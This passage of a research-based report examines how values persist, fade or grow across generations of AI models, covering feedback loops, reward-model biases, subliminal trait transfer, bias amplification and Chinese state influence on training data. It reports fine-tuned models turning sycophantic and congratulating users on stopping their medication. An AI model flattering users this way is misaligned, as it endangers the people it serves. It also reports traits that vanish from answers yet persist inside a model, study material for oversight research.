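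The outcome is also unstable when two answers have almost equal average scores, because a tiny change can determine which one takes over. In theory, two ecosystems whose raters hold nearly identical opinions could end up with opposite answers to a question on which both groups are almost evenly split. But weak preferences act slowly. A judge who raises the odds of an answer by 5% each round needs about 60 rounds to raise its probability from 50% to 95%.

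Reference data make the loop more predictable. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the share of reference data is above (K − 1)/K, the same threshold as before, the loop quickly approaches the same end point from any start. Small changes in the scores then have only small effects. Below the threshold, nobody has yet proved whether a loop with a finite number of candidates always converges.

The result about minority views depends on their model's assumption that taste varies independently from one candidate to the next, as if a different person scored each answer. If one person instead chooses from each whole set of candidates, and the sets are large, people in the minority keep finding and choosing the answers they like. The favourable share then settles at 80% if 60% of people double the odds of the favourable answer and 40% halve them.

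If each person sees only two candidates, the favourable share rises to 100%, because the favourable answer wins 53% of the pairs in which the two answers differ and this small advantage accumulates. This could matter in practice, since pairwise comparison is the standard format for preference data.

### Users who change with the model

In all these examples, the judges' opinions stay the same however long they use the model. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, doubt that this is realistic, citing earlier evidence that biased AI writing assistants shift users' opinions on their topic.

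In one model of this process, every answer has a list of features, such as tone or topic, and users have a preference weight for each feature. An answer's score measures how well its features match the weights. After each round, the weights move a fraction β of the way towards the average features of the new AI model's answers.

If the model trains only on curated output, the lineage can end at any of the possible answers, with the model giving only that answer and users having come to prefer it. An answer takes over completely if it starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and users' preferences. With enough reference data, the lineage reaches the same end point wherever it starts.

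A two-answer version illustrates how this could affect two closed user populations. One lineage starts with 55% favourable answers and the other with 45%. After every round, each lineage's users adopt their model's mix of opinions (β = 1). If p is the current favourable share, the next round multiplies the odds of a favourable answer by e^(2p − 1). The table compares the resulting gap with that in the earlier example, in which fixed judges double and halve the odds.

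| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap with fixed, opposite judges (points) | 0 | 33 | 60 | 78 | 88 | 94 | 97 | 98 | 99 |
| Gap with users who adopt their model's opinions (points) | 10 | 15 | 22 | 32 | 46 | 62 | 78 | 89 | 95 |

With adaptable users, the gap starts small and its growth speeds up for several rounds. None of these users began with a strong opinion, and the two populations differed by only ten points. An observer who measured only the first two or three generations could easily underestimate how large the gap would become.

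If a shared reference set with 50% favourable answers makes up 10% of each round's data, the lineages still settle 83 percentage points apart. If it makes up more than a third, both return to 50% favourable answers.

However, it matters that both lineages share the set. Suppose instead that half of each lineage's data comes from its own population, and that favourable texts make up 55% of the total in one country and 45% in the other. Each lineage then has a single end point, but the two end points are 19 percentage points apart, almost twice the 10-point difference between the populations. Under chance drift alone, local reference data moved the lineages only as far apart as the populations.

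Wei and colleagues' general guarantee requires far more reference data than this example does. Their parameter τ measures how sharply users distinguish between answers. At τ = 1, as in the example, the guarantee applies only if reference data make up more than 99.7% of the training data. This condition covers the worst case, and their experiments suggest that much less reference data can be enough.

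In one experiment, an image model trained for 20 rounds on its own curated output. When the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95%. When they initially preferred cats, cats became dominant instead. When real photographs made up 90% of the training data, the categories stayed nearly equal whichever category users initially preferred. A text version of the experiment used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and news articles on four subjects. A preference for sport raised its share to over 90% by the tenth round, although the results were less regular than the image results. GPT-2's output was uneven even when it trained only on an equal mix of real articles.

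These experiments provide little evidence about changing opinions, because the simulated users moved only 1% of the way towards the model each round. After 20 rounds, they kept about four-fifths of the weight on their original preferences, so they behaved much like fixed judges. When the team raised the rate to 30%, users first drifted towards the model's even mix, which slowed the takeover. The theory also treats all users as one average person on one platform. Wei and colleagues leave separate groups and competing platforms to future work, so applying the theory to two national populations is an extrapolation.

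### How much real feedback concerns values

The examples assume that judges choose between options that differ. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) checked whether this is true of widely used training data in *Value Drifts*. They trained Llama and Qwen models with three to eight billion parameters and asked them 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

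Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers early and often strongly. A Llama model became 38 percentage points more neutral on immigration after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5. The same model became 15 points more supportive after training on Alpaca, a set of model-written instructions and answers. Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, and any effect on opinions about immigration was incidental.

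Preference tuning on two popular datasets usually changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, but some were sizeable, such as a 27-point rise in support on climate change under one algorithm. They attribute the generally weak effect to the data, in which the chosen and rejected answers take similar positions and differ mostly in style and length. On this account, the candidate answers vary too little in their values for selection to have much effect.

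To test this explanation, the team had a Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. DPO now strongly reinforced the chosen position when the model already leaned that way, and moved the model partway toward it when it did not. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm traditionally used for RLHF, hardly changed the model's positions on immigration because of its penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned version. A weaker penalty allowed larger changes.

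The choice of example answers for fine-tuning matters at least as much as the opinions of raters. If a developer generates many of these answers with its previous model and keeps the best, it creates a curation loop at the stage where values seem easiest to change.

### Who supplies the feedback

Public datasets give only a partial picture of how feedback differs between ecosystems, and they are less local than their languages suggest. *COIG-P* (2025), for example, describes a Chinese preference dataset of about a million pairs of chosen and rejected answers, which language models labelled without human annotators. It reports that Chinese preference data on human values remain scarce and that most existing Chinese datasets made the models in its tests worse. Developers who train on this dataset are using model judgements in Chinese, which could differ from the judgements of Chinese people.

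Other projects collect feedback from people. *CARE* (2025) recruited native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, who largely agreed with others from their own culture about which answers fitted that culture. But all the annotators except five Japanese workers were international students, whose views may differ from those of people who stayed in their home countries. The dataset is also small. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) lists 11,865 items from it, about 1% of the size of COIG-P.

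*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They chose among answers that all came from one American model, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers instructed the model to write responses that represented diverse values, which should increase the variety of opinions, but annotators in every country could still choose only from the opinions Llama produced.

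Feedback that large developers collect from their own users may be much more local, since a Chinese chatbot's users are mostly Chinese. This feedback is also the most likely to change as users adapt to the model.

Written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, should be steadier because they change only when the developer rewrites them. A model that ranks answers by such a document is closer to the theorem's fixed judge. But the model still has to interpret the document, and a new generation may interpret it differently.

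### Judges that inherit their values

Developers normally build a reward model from an existing language model, and it keeps some of that model's values, so it is not a neutral record of what raters prefer. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They examined how the reward models scored different one-word answers to 54 variations of questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

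The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while the Gemma-based models did so for words about relationships, such as "friends". In an earlier comparison of two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the Llama-based one scored "Freedom" highest and the Gemma-based one scored "Love" highest. Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the underlying language models, including the versions that had not been fine-tuned.

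To test whether feedback could remove the difference, the researchers trained their own reward models from both base models with identical data and settings. On one dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. The reward models needed around 100,000 pairs or more to become close. Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because that team's method is designed to preserve features of the base model.

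An exploratory test with Alibaba's Qwen found a more persistent difference. The Qwen-based reward model favoured relationship words even more than the Gemma-based one, and its distance from the others did not shrink during training; if anything, it seemed to grow. The two American bases, Llama and Gemma, also differ from each other, and Gemma leans the same way as Qwen, so the divide is not simply between China and the West. The evidence comes mostly from one-word answers, and the reward models the team trained itself had only two or three billion parameters. In the underlying language models, however, the difference between Llama and Gemma generally increased with size.

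Other measurements also suggest that the choice of reward model matters. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and that prompting them to represent a particular group does not fully correct this. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), leading reward models tend to prefer stereotypical text about gender and professions but anti-stereotypical text about race and religion. These biases can cancel out in an overall score, and their direction varies between models, so two developers could choose equally well-rated reward models and select for different biases.

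In RLHF, a base model's leanings affect the result both as the starting point for training and through the reward model's scores. If each generation also becomes the base for the next reward model, two lineages could move apart even if their human raters' opinions stayed the same. Fresh human comparisons would work against this, but Christian and colleagues found that about 100,000 pairs were enough for Llama and Gemma and not for Qwen.

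## Whether a value persists, fades or grows over generations

Christian and colleagues showed that a reward model keeps some of the leanings of the language model it is built on. That is inheritance over a single step, but the argument for divergence depends on values surviving many steps. Several teams have tested this by planting a trait in a model, or picking one it already has, then training the next model on its output and repeating. If a trait fades, so does any difference it made between two lineages, but if it grows in only one of them, the two diverge.

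### Traits planted by fine-tuning

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) The test covered seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about the chipmaker Nvidia's shares, and "misalignment", which here meant a habit of giving reckless financial advice. In each run, the researchers first fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples of one trait. That model then produced the training data for the next, and so on.

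Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers to 12 questions per trait from 1 to 100, separately for trait strength and coherence. The questions allowed the trait to appear without asking for it, as in "When is the best time to start a new project?" A run counts as amplification if the trait score is at least 15 points above the starting model's at the fourth cycle or later. The team chose 15 points to exceed the noise between runs. The threshold is sensible for catching runaway growth, but it would miss a slow rise of two points per cycle, which could separate two lineages over enough generations.

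In the simplest version of the experiment, each cycle fine-tuned the original model afresh on the previous cycle's answers to requests for life advice, so only text passed from one generation to the next. With enough text, traits held steady, and the bliss trait lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing. With very little text, the results were erratic. When a run began with 24 examples of superstitious optimism and passed on 40 answers per cycle, the trait rose almost to its maximum, but with 26 examples it had nearly vanished by the sixth cycle.

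These bursts of growth rarely recurred. Roe and colleagues reran the settings that had produced them, using new random seeds. When they kept the same starting model, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 reruns, and 36 of those 43 involved hopelessness. When they retrained the starting model as well, it grew in one of 170.

The team also had models write standalone documents instead of answers, to imitate on a small scale how web text enters pretraining. They tested three traits and four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Only 12 of 270 runs met the definition of amplification. In the clearest cases, the trait grew when each generation passed on 30 documents but not when it passed on 50.

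When a value grew stronger over generations, the model's writing usually deteriorated badly. The superstitious model came to answer in strings of lucky emojis, and the hopeless ones repeated apologies or echoed the question. A developer would be unlikely to release such a model, so this kind of amplification tends to be self-limiting. The amplified sycophantic models were an exception. They fell into stock phrases of praise but stayed fluent, and they congratulated users on plans such as giving up their medication.

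### A preference passed on through numbers

In those experiments, each generation received text that openly displayed the trait. Vo and colleagues instead studied subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through data that does not mention it. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples expressing a liking for owls, then had this teacher model continue 30,000 number sequences. A filter discarded every answer that contained anything except digits, spaces and punctuation. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen model on the remaining sequences, then used it to generate the numbers for training the next fresh copy, and continued this way for ten generations.

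The team ran three such lineages and asked each model 20 questions that invited it to choose an animal. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model, before any of this training, never mentioned them in 300 attempts. Most of the loss came at the first step, the only one where the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. After that, each generation lost about a tenth of its predecessor's preference, and the losses slowed towards the end. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the preference would disappear or level off.

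Besides counting owls, Vo and colleagues looked inside the models. At each of its layers, a language model represents the text it has read as a long list of numbers, called activations, and fine-tuning shifts them. To build their probe, the researchers put 20 animal questions to a teacher and to the original model, recorded the activations at the last token of each question, and averaged the difference. This gives a direction, v, that leads from the original towards an owl-lover. They then scored any later model M on a question q, taken from a separate set, by how far its activations h had moved along that direction:

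score = v · [h(M, q) − h(original, q)]

For each lineage, they built v from the teachers of the other two, so that a student's score could not come from quirks of its own ancestor. In the tenth generation, the probe score at layer 24 of 28 was still 57.5% of the teacher's, compared with 21.1% for behaviour.

The two measures gave conflicting results when the team replaced Qwen's default system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, with a blank one. All the students had trained under the default prompt. Under the blank prompt, the tenth-generation models mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, yet the probe gave a positive score on every question in every lineage. The researchers then took the difference in activations between a tenth-generation student and the original model and added it to the original's activations. With this addition, the original mentioned owls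 in 19% of its answers under the blank prompt. Adding similar differences from two control lineages produced no mentions of owls. One of these lineages began with an ordinary copy of the original model, and the other with a teacher whose preference for owls did not pass to its students.

So a value can disappear from a model's answers in one setting and still be present in the model. A questionnaire given under an unfamiliar prompt could miss a difference between lineages that still exists. The probe does not easily solve this problem, because building it requires a teacher that is known to have the trait.

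Vo and colleagues also chose two of the three teachers because so much of their output passed the filter; they had fixed the third in advance. The team had trained eight teachers that differed only in their random seeds. All eight mentioned owls every time, but the share of their number sequences that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, because some teachers kept writing words. The control lineage that lost the preference had a teacher that wrote mostly text. A typical teacher would probably transmit less than these three did, so the 21.1% figure best describes chains that transmit well.

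### Preference tuning that builds on the last model

Roe and colleagues found that traits grew reliably in only one setting, DPO with weights carried over from one cycle to the next. At every cycle, the latest model wrote the chosen answers and the original model wrote the rejected ones, as if users always preferred the newest version. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, superstitious optimism and bliss rose strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment very little. In the optimism runs, models from the first cycles scored about the same as the original, so a trait too weak to notice at the start could still grow to an extreme.

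When each cycle instead restarted from the original model, the growth mostly vanished. A short calculation helps to explain why. For pairs like these, the score that best fits DPO's comparisons is the logarithm of how much likelier the latest model is than the original to give an answer. Let L be the trait's strength, measured as the amount by which the latest model's log-odds of showing it exceed the original's. If one cycle of training adds k times L to whichever model it starts from, then:

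weights carried forward: L(t+1) = L(t) + k · L(t)

restart from the original: L(t+1) = k · L(t)

With k = 0.5 and a starting strength of 1, four cycles take the trait to 5.1 if the weights carry over and to 0.06 if they don't. When weights carry over, the trait grows for any positive k. With restarts, it grows only if k is greater than 1, meaning each new model must end up with a stronger trait than the model it learned from. Roe and colleagues saw some growth after restarts when they combined a large dataset with a learning rate that stayed high, both of which would increase k, but the scores stopped rising after the second cycle.

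Carrying weights forward was not enough to amplify the trait. When the team repeatedly trained one model on its own documents without restarting, they found no significant amplification. This makes sense because a model already predicts a fair sample of its own writing as well as it can, so on average the training has nothing to correct. DPO adds a direction because the rejected answers come from an older model, and each cycle pushes the new model further away from it. The trait also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two versions back instead of the original.

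This setup resembles the one in which Wei and colleagues' users adopt their model's opinions, because the standard moves with the model. A developer would also be slowest to notice the change in this setting. Coherence scores stayed high in most of the optimism runs, although sentences became much shorter in the amplified models the team examined. Real feedback may not behave this way. In the popular preference datasets that Bhatia and colleagues examined, the chosen and rejected answers mostly took similar positions, which would leave k close to zero for political values. It could be much larger for a trait that users reward directly, such as flattery.

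### Biases that were already in the model

Two other experiments found growth without planting a value first. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tracked political slant across generations of GPT-2. They fine-tuned the model on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then rewrote the articles by continuing each 64-token block, and the next generation was trained on the rewritten articles. They measured slant with a classifier trained on other articles from the same period.

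Before any fine-tuning, GPT-2 already produced 46.8% right-leaning articles and 47.9% centrist ones. After training on the balanced set, the right-leaning share was 53.7%. It rose to 67.6% by the sixth generation and then levelled off. The centrist share stayed near 35% across generations, so almost all of the growth came from a fall in the left-leaning share. In the rewritten versions of one article, "illegal immigrants" replaced "undocumented immigrant" from the start, and by the fourth generation the text was mostly praise of Donald Trump's character.

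Keeping 10% of the real articles in each round reversed the trend, and the right-leaning share ended at 41.9%. In a second run that began with only centrist articles, the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2% even with 10% of the real articles kept. Wang and colleagues conclude from this second run that human data cannot be relied on to stop bias from growing. But the real articles in that run were all centrist, so the lineage was moving towards its reference data, as lineages do in the simple models of drift and selection. The result is a good illustration of how local reference data can pull a lineage to one side, but weaker evidence that bias reinforces itself.

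The team also argues that bias and model collapse have separate causes, because different neurons changed with each. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 correlated with the bias, 1,033 with the quality of the text and 389 with both. Two unrelated sets of those sizes would share about 364 neurons by chance, so the overlap is consistent with separate causes, but it would also be about the same if many of the correlations were noise. Simulations in the 2025 conference version of *Bias Amplification* support the argument more directly, because bias grew in them without any sampling error.

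Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied gender stereotypes about jobs. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies covering 28 professions, then for five rounds on biographies it wrote itself. In the "seeded" version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography. In the "few-shot" version, it saw three real examples and wrote a new one. The researchers ran each version twice, once carrying the weights forward and once restarting every round from a fixed earlier model.

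In the bias test, the model read real biographies and chose between two professions for each. The bias score combines the differences between its accuracy for men and for women in each profession, and is zero if gender makes no difference to accuracy. The original model scored 10.3, and training on human biographies raised the score to 13.2.

| Training after the first human round | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
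|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies again | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Seeded, weights carried forward | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Seeded, restarted each round | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Few-shot, weights carried forward | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Few-shot, restarted each round | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

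The human-only row matters most because it shows that further training alone does not widen the gap. Every version with synthetic text widened the gap within one round, when general ability had barely fallen. The largest changes were in particular professions. In the seeded version with carried weights, the model's accuracy on attorneys was 21 points higher for men than for women at the start and 49 points higher after five rounds. For nurses, the gap in favor of women grew from 9 points to 43.

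Proskurina and colleagues conclude that carrying weights forward makes the effect stronger. The seeded rows support this, as does a separate stereotype measure, which doubled with carried weights and rose by less than a third with restarts. The few-shot rows show the opposite. There, the gap with carried weights rose and then returned almost to its starting value, probably because the model had become too degraded to apply its stereotypes. Its score on a four-option general knowledge test had dropped to 24.6%, no better than guessing. With restarts and seeded text, most of the increase came in the first round, with no clear trend afterwards. That pattern would give two lineages a difference that lasts but does not grow. Neighbouring rounds also differ by three or four points, so the finer distinctions between the rows may not be real.

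### Why some traits grow and others fade

The most important difference between these experiments is probably where the trait came from. Roe et al. and Vo et al. planted traits that the original models hardly showed, so each restart brought back a model without the trait, which had to learn it again from imperfect evidence. GPT-2's tilt to the right and Qwen's gender stereotypes were already in the original models, so each restart restored them.

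*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* offers a theory that fits this pattern. It draws on research on human culture, in which psychologists study chains of people who each learn from the previous person's output. As Roe and colleagues summarise it, the theory treats each model as combining the data with its prior expectations, and it proves that biases in those expectations grow along the chain. On this view, a lineage's tendencies depend more on its base model than on what was trained into the first generation. The chains of tweets by American senators, which mostly drifted to the centre or the left wherever they started, look like another case.

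The theory also suggests that the values of two ecosystems should move closer together if both restart from the same base model or very similar ones. If each restarts from its own base model, their values should move apart until each ecosystem reaches its base model's leanings.

How a model picks its words also affects whether a slant grows. Wang and colleagues had GPT-2 always choose the most likely continuation, to make the results easier to reproduce. Suppose a model gives "illegal" a probability of 54% and "undocumented" 46%. If it picks words at random according to these probabilities, the next generation is trained on roughly the same split, but if it always picks the more likely word, the next generation is trained only on "illegal". A slight leaning can therefore become absolute in one generation, which may be a large part of why the slant in GPT-2 grew so fast.

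Proskurina and colleagues used a temperature of 0.9, which makes likely words slightly more likely. If a single word determines the model's choice and each generation copies the previous one perfectly, this setting raises a 60% preference to 67% after five generations. Developers often use similar settings, so many lineages could share this modest effect.

Software can exert an even less visible push. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) traced rapid collapse in several small models to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. vLLM uses random numbers to pick each word. If a researcher sets one random seed for a whole batch of requests, every request receives the same random numbers, which favour the same words at the same positions in unrelated texts. If the researcher reuses the seed in the next generation, those words appear even more often, because the model has learned to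 prefer them.

When Liu and Han reused the same random seed in every generation, the share of distinct four-word sequences in one model's output fell from 98% to 15% in three generations. When they changed the seed each generation, it ended at 95%. They restarted from the original weights each time, so restarting does not protect against a bias that acts in the same direction every generation. The effect concerns phrases, not values, but reusing a seed could distort any experiment of this kind. Liu and Han found signs of the same fault in the released data of a peer-reviewed study of model collapse.

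In these results, a trait grows if something pushes it in the same direction in every generation. The push can come from the base model, the way the model picks words, or the people or models that judge its answers. Small pushes add up when each generation starts from the previous one's weights, whereas restarting limits each generation to what its training data can teach. Copying alone adds no such push, so planted traits at best stay as strong as they were.

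### From small experiments to frontier models

All of these models are small by current standards. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the gender experiments used a model with half a billion parameters. Roe and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and traits behaved much as they did in a model with four billion, so size alone may not change the results. However, their most worrying results, from DPO, come only from the four-billion model. The datasets were also tiny. Most runs passed on a few dozen to a few hundred examples per generation, and traits became steadier as that number rose. A developer that fine-tunes on hundreds of thousands of model-written answers should therefore expect traits to pass on faithfully more than to swing widely.

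The training method could matter more than size. Roe and colleagues and Vo and colleagues both used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. According to Vo and colleagues, one other team found that subliminal learning disappears when all the weights are trained, and another found it reliably only under low-rank training. So the owl preference might not survive even one step in a model trained the usual way. That would matter less for ordinary values, which a lineage passes on in plain text. The gender experiments trained all the weights, and the bias still grew.

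A single planted trait is also an imperfect proxy for a value. Nothing in the owl experiment reinforced the preference for owls, whereas human text, raters and written principles reinforce a model's views on family or free speech in every generation. Real values should therefore fade more slowly than planted ones. They may also be less likely to grow, because the same sources keep them stable.

Developers probably both restart and carry weights forward. Roe and colleagues write that companies often update deployed models on new preference data from users, which resembles carrying weights forward, and they recommend limiting how many such updates build on one another. A new base model is closer to a restart, but it differs from the original because its pretraining text is more recent and contains more output from earlier models, and its predecessors may generate much of its fine-tuning data.

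A lineage could therefore alternate between growth and loss. With k = 0.5, three updates in a row multiply a trait's strength by about 3.4. If a fifth of that strength survives the move to the next base model, the trait is weaker than it was one base model earlier and will eventually fade. If two-fifths survives, the trait is stronger and will keep growing. None of these experiments measured either the growth from updates or the fraction that survives in a commercial model. A developer could estimate both by giving the same value tests to every update and every new base model, under the prompts that its users see.

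## State control of training data and rules on model output

Two countries' models can keep behaving differently even if the difference doesn't grow from one generation to the next. Suppose a regulator requires every public model to refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list, and a developer's new base model refuses only 5%. The developer trains it to refuse 95%. Half the effect of that training survives in the next base model, which refuses 50%, so the developer trains that one up to 95% as well. If foreign models refuse 5%, the gap between released models is 90 points in every generation. The gap lasts because the regulator keeps enforcing the rule. If the rule were dropped, the gap would shrink to 45 points in the next generation, then to about 22, and keep shrinking.

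Government control is another possible explanation for any gap in values between Chinese and American models. Governments can create such a gap by regulating what models say or by controlling the media whose text the models learn from. Media control is less obvious, and it also affects foreign developers.

### State media in the training text

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this route in six studies, five of them about China. They began with two collections of text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated: 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset built from web pages, for five-word sequences that also appeared in these articles.

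About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part, matched. That is roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of this text.

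Companies rarely publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of state text in commercial models. The researchers gave GPT and Claude models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed 3% to 10% of the phrases almost word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The phrases were very probably in the models' training data, but this does not show whether they changed the models' other answers.

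Only the third study altered the training data, so it provides the only direct causal evidence that state media can shift a model's answers. The team started with Llama-2-13b, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese, and continued pretraining separate versions on three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, unscripted but state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, and random web pages without state text. They then gave every version the same English instruction training. Finally, they used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a version that had received only the instruction training.

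After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more pro-government answer nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said it is, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles said China is a democratic country.

The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, though less so. Part of the shift therefore came from training on more Chinese text of any kind, and the effect of scripting is smaller than the 80% figure suggests. The experiment probably also exaggerates the effect on a commercial model, because the new documents came at the end of pretraining, when they have the most influence, and the model had little other Chinese text to balance them.

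In the fourth study, the researchers put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. Nine raters compared GPT-3.5's answers, translated into a common language, without knowing which prompt had produced each one. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons, against 52.8%, close to chance, for questions about other subjects. When a language model was the judge, the effect was larger in the bigger models, at 88% for Claude Opus and 69% for Claude Sonnet. In the fifth study, questions from real users produced the same pattern.

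These comparisons show that asking in Chinese causes more favourable answers, since only the language of the question changed. They cannot show that state media are the reason, because people who write in Chinese might write more favourably about China than people who write in English even without state interference.

The sixth study helps with this problem by looking beyond China. It covers 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Models gave more pro-government answers in the local language than in English for countries where the press is less free. Where it is freest, the answers differed little or were slightly less pro-government in the local language. This is a correlation, and countries with controlled media differ from others in many ways. It held with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language and with other measures of press freedom.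 Waight and colleagues have since repeated the memorisation, language and cross-country studies on newer models.

The team argues that no single study is decisive and that state influence on training data best explains the results of all six together. They make a convincing case that the influence exists, but its size in any commercial model is still unknown.

The models in these audits are American, and state media pull them towards Beijing's positions, mostly when the conversation is in Chinese. This should narrow the gap between American and Chinese models in that language. *Position* (2026), an essay on how governments could misuse alignment methods, likewise attributes the self-censorship of Western models in simplified Chinese to the available training text. The pull may be getting stronger, since Waight and colleagues cite research on a decade of growth in government-written news under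 Xi Jinping. A growing supply of such text could push each new model further towards Beijing's positions than the last, even if the new model inherited nothing from its predecessor.

Training text does not seem to account for most of the difference between the two countries' models, though. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, reasoned that if it did, the language of the question should matter more than the origin of the model. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. Every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models.

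### What China requires of public models

China's main rules on chatbots, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect on 15 August 2023. According to Pan and Xu, Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". The article prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. Developers must use lawful training data and retrain models that produce illegal content. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before release. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

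The tests are in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It builds on a technical document of the same title that National Technical Committee 260, a cybersecurity standards body, published in February 2024. The "T" in the standard's number, GB/T 45654, marks it as recommended, but according to its introduction it supports registration and testing.

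The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are classed as violations of socialist core values, including subversion and separatism but also terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods. Another nine are kinds of discrimination, and the rest concern matters such as privacy, defamation, trade secrets and unreliable answers. A compliance officer in Europe or America would recognise most of the list, apart from the few items that protect the state, its unity and its image.

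| Stage | What the standard asks for |
|---|---|
| Choosing data | Reject any source in which more than 5% of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy" |
| Filtering data | Filter everything; at least 96% of a manual sample and 98% of an automated sample must be acceptable |
| Labelling safety data | A second person approves every item |
| Testing answers | At least 90% of answers to 1,000 or more test questions must be free of all 31 risks |
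| Testing refusals | Refuse at least 95% of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of permitted ones |
| Updating the model | Repeat the safety assessment after every important update |
| Running on a phone or other device | Screen answers against a keyword list |

The test of answers applies to the model's output before other software processes it. To pass, a developer therefore has to change the model itself rather than put a strict filter around an unrestricted one.

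The permitted questions in the refusal test include ones about China's political system, beliefs, history and heroes, so a model that declines to discuss these subjects fails. Its answers must also avoid all 31 risks, so the standard affects what models say about Chinese politics as well as when they refuse to answer.

The fixed pass marks, such as the 95% rule, set a level that each new model must reach, so they give no reason to expect the gap to grow. The topics can change, however, since developers are supposed to update their question banks at least monthly and their keyword lists at least weekly. If a subject becomes politically sensitive, a gap could open where the two countries' models had previously agreed. That gap would follow events instead of building up over model generations.

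The standard leaves the Chinese ecosystem open to foreign data, provided the developer combines it "reasonably" with domestic data, but does not define "reasonably". It also calls for several sources in each language. A companion standard covers pretraining and fine-tuning data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft of the companion standard that puts violations of socialist core values first in its own list of risks.

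Enforcement also tightened in 2025, when the regulator ran a campaign against the misuse of AI from April to July. Pan and Xu quote the regulator as saying that BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and that 360 and another company improved their blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content. The final standard is much more detailed than the 2024 draft, with additions on personal information and copyright. In a note on its translation of the standard, CSET questions whether the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so fast.

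### Did the rules change the models?

A gap caused by the rules should match them in timing and topic. Pan and Xu provide limited evidence on timing. They tested a version of the Chinese model ChatGLM that predates the 2023 Measures. It refused 10% of their questions in Chinese, while three Chinese models from after the Measures refused between 32% and 60%. Foreign models changed little over the same period. But only one Chinese model, from one developer, represents the period before the Measures, and it might have been more permissive anyway. Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and can't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

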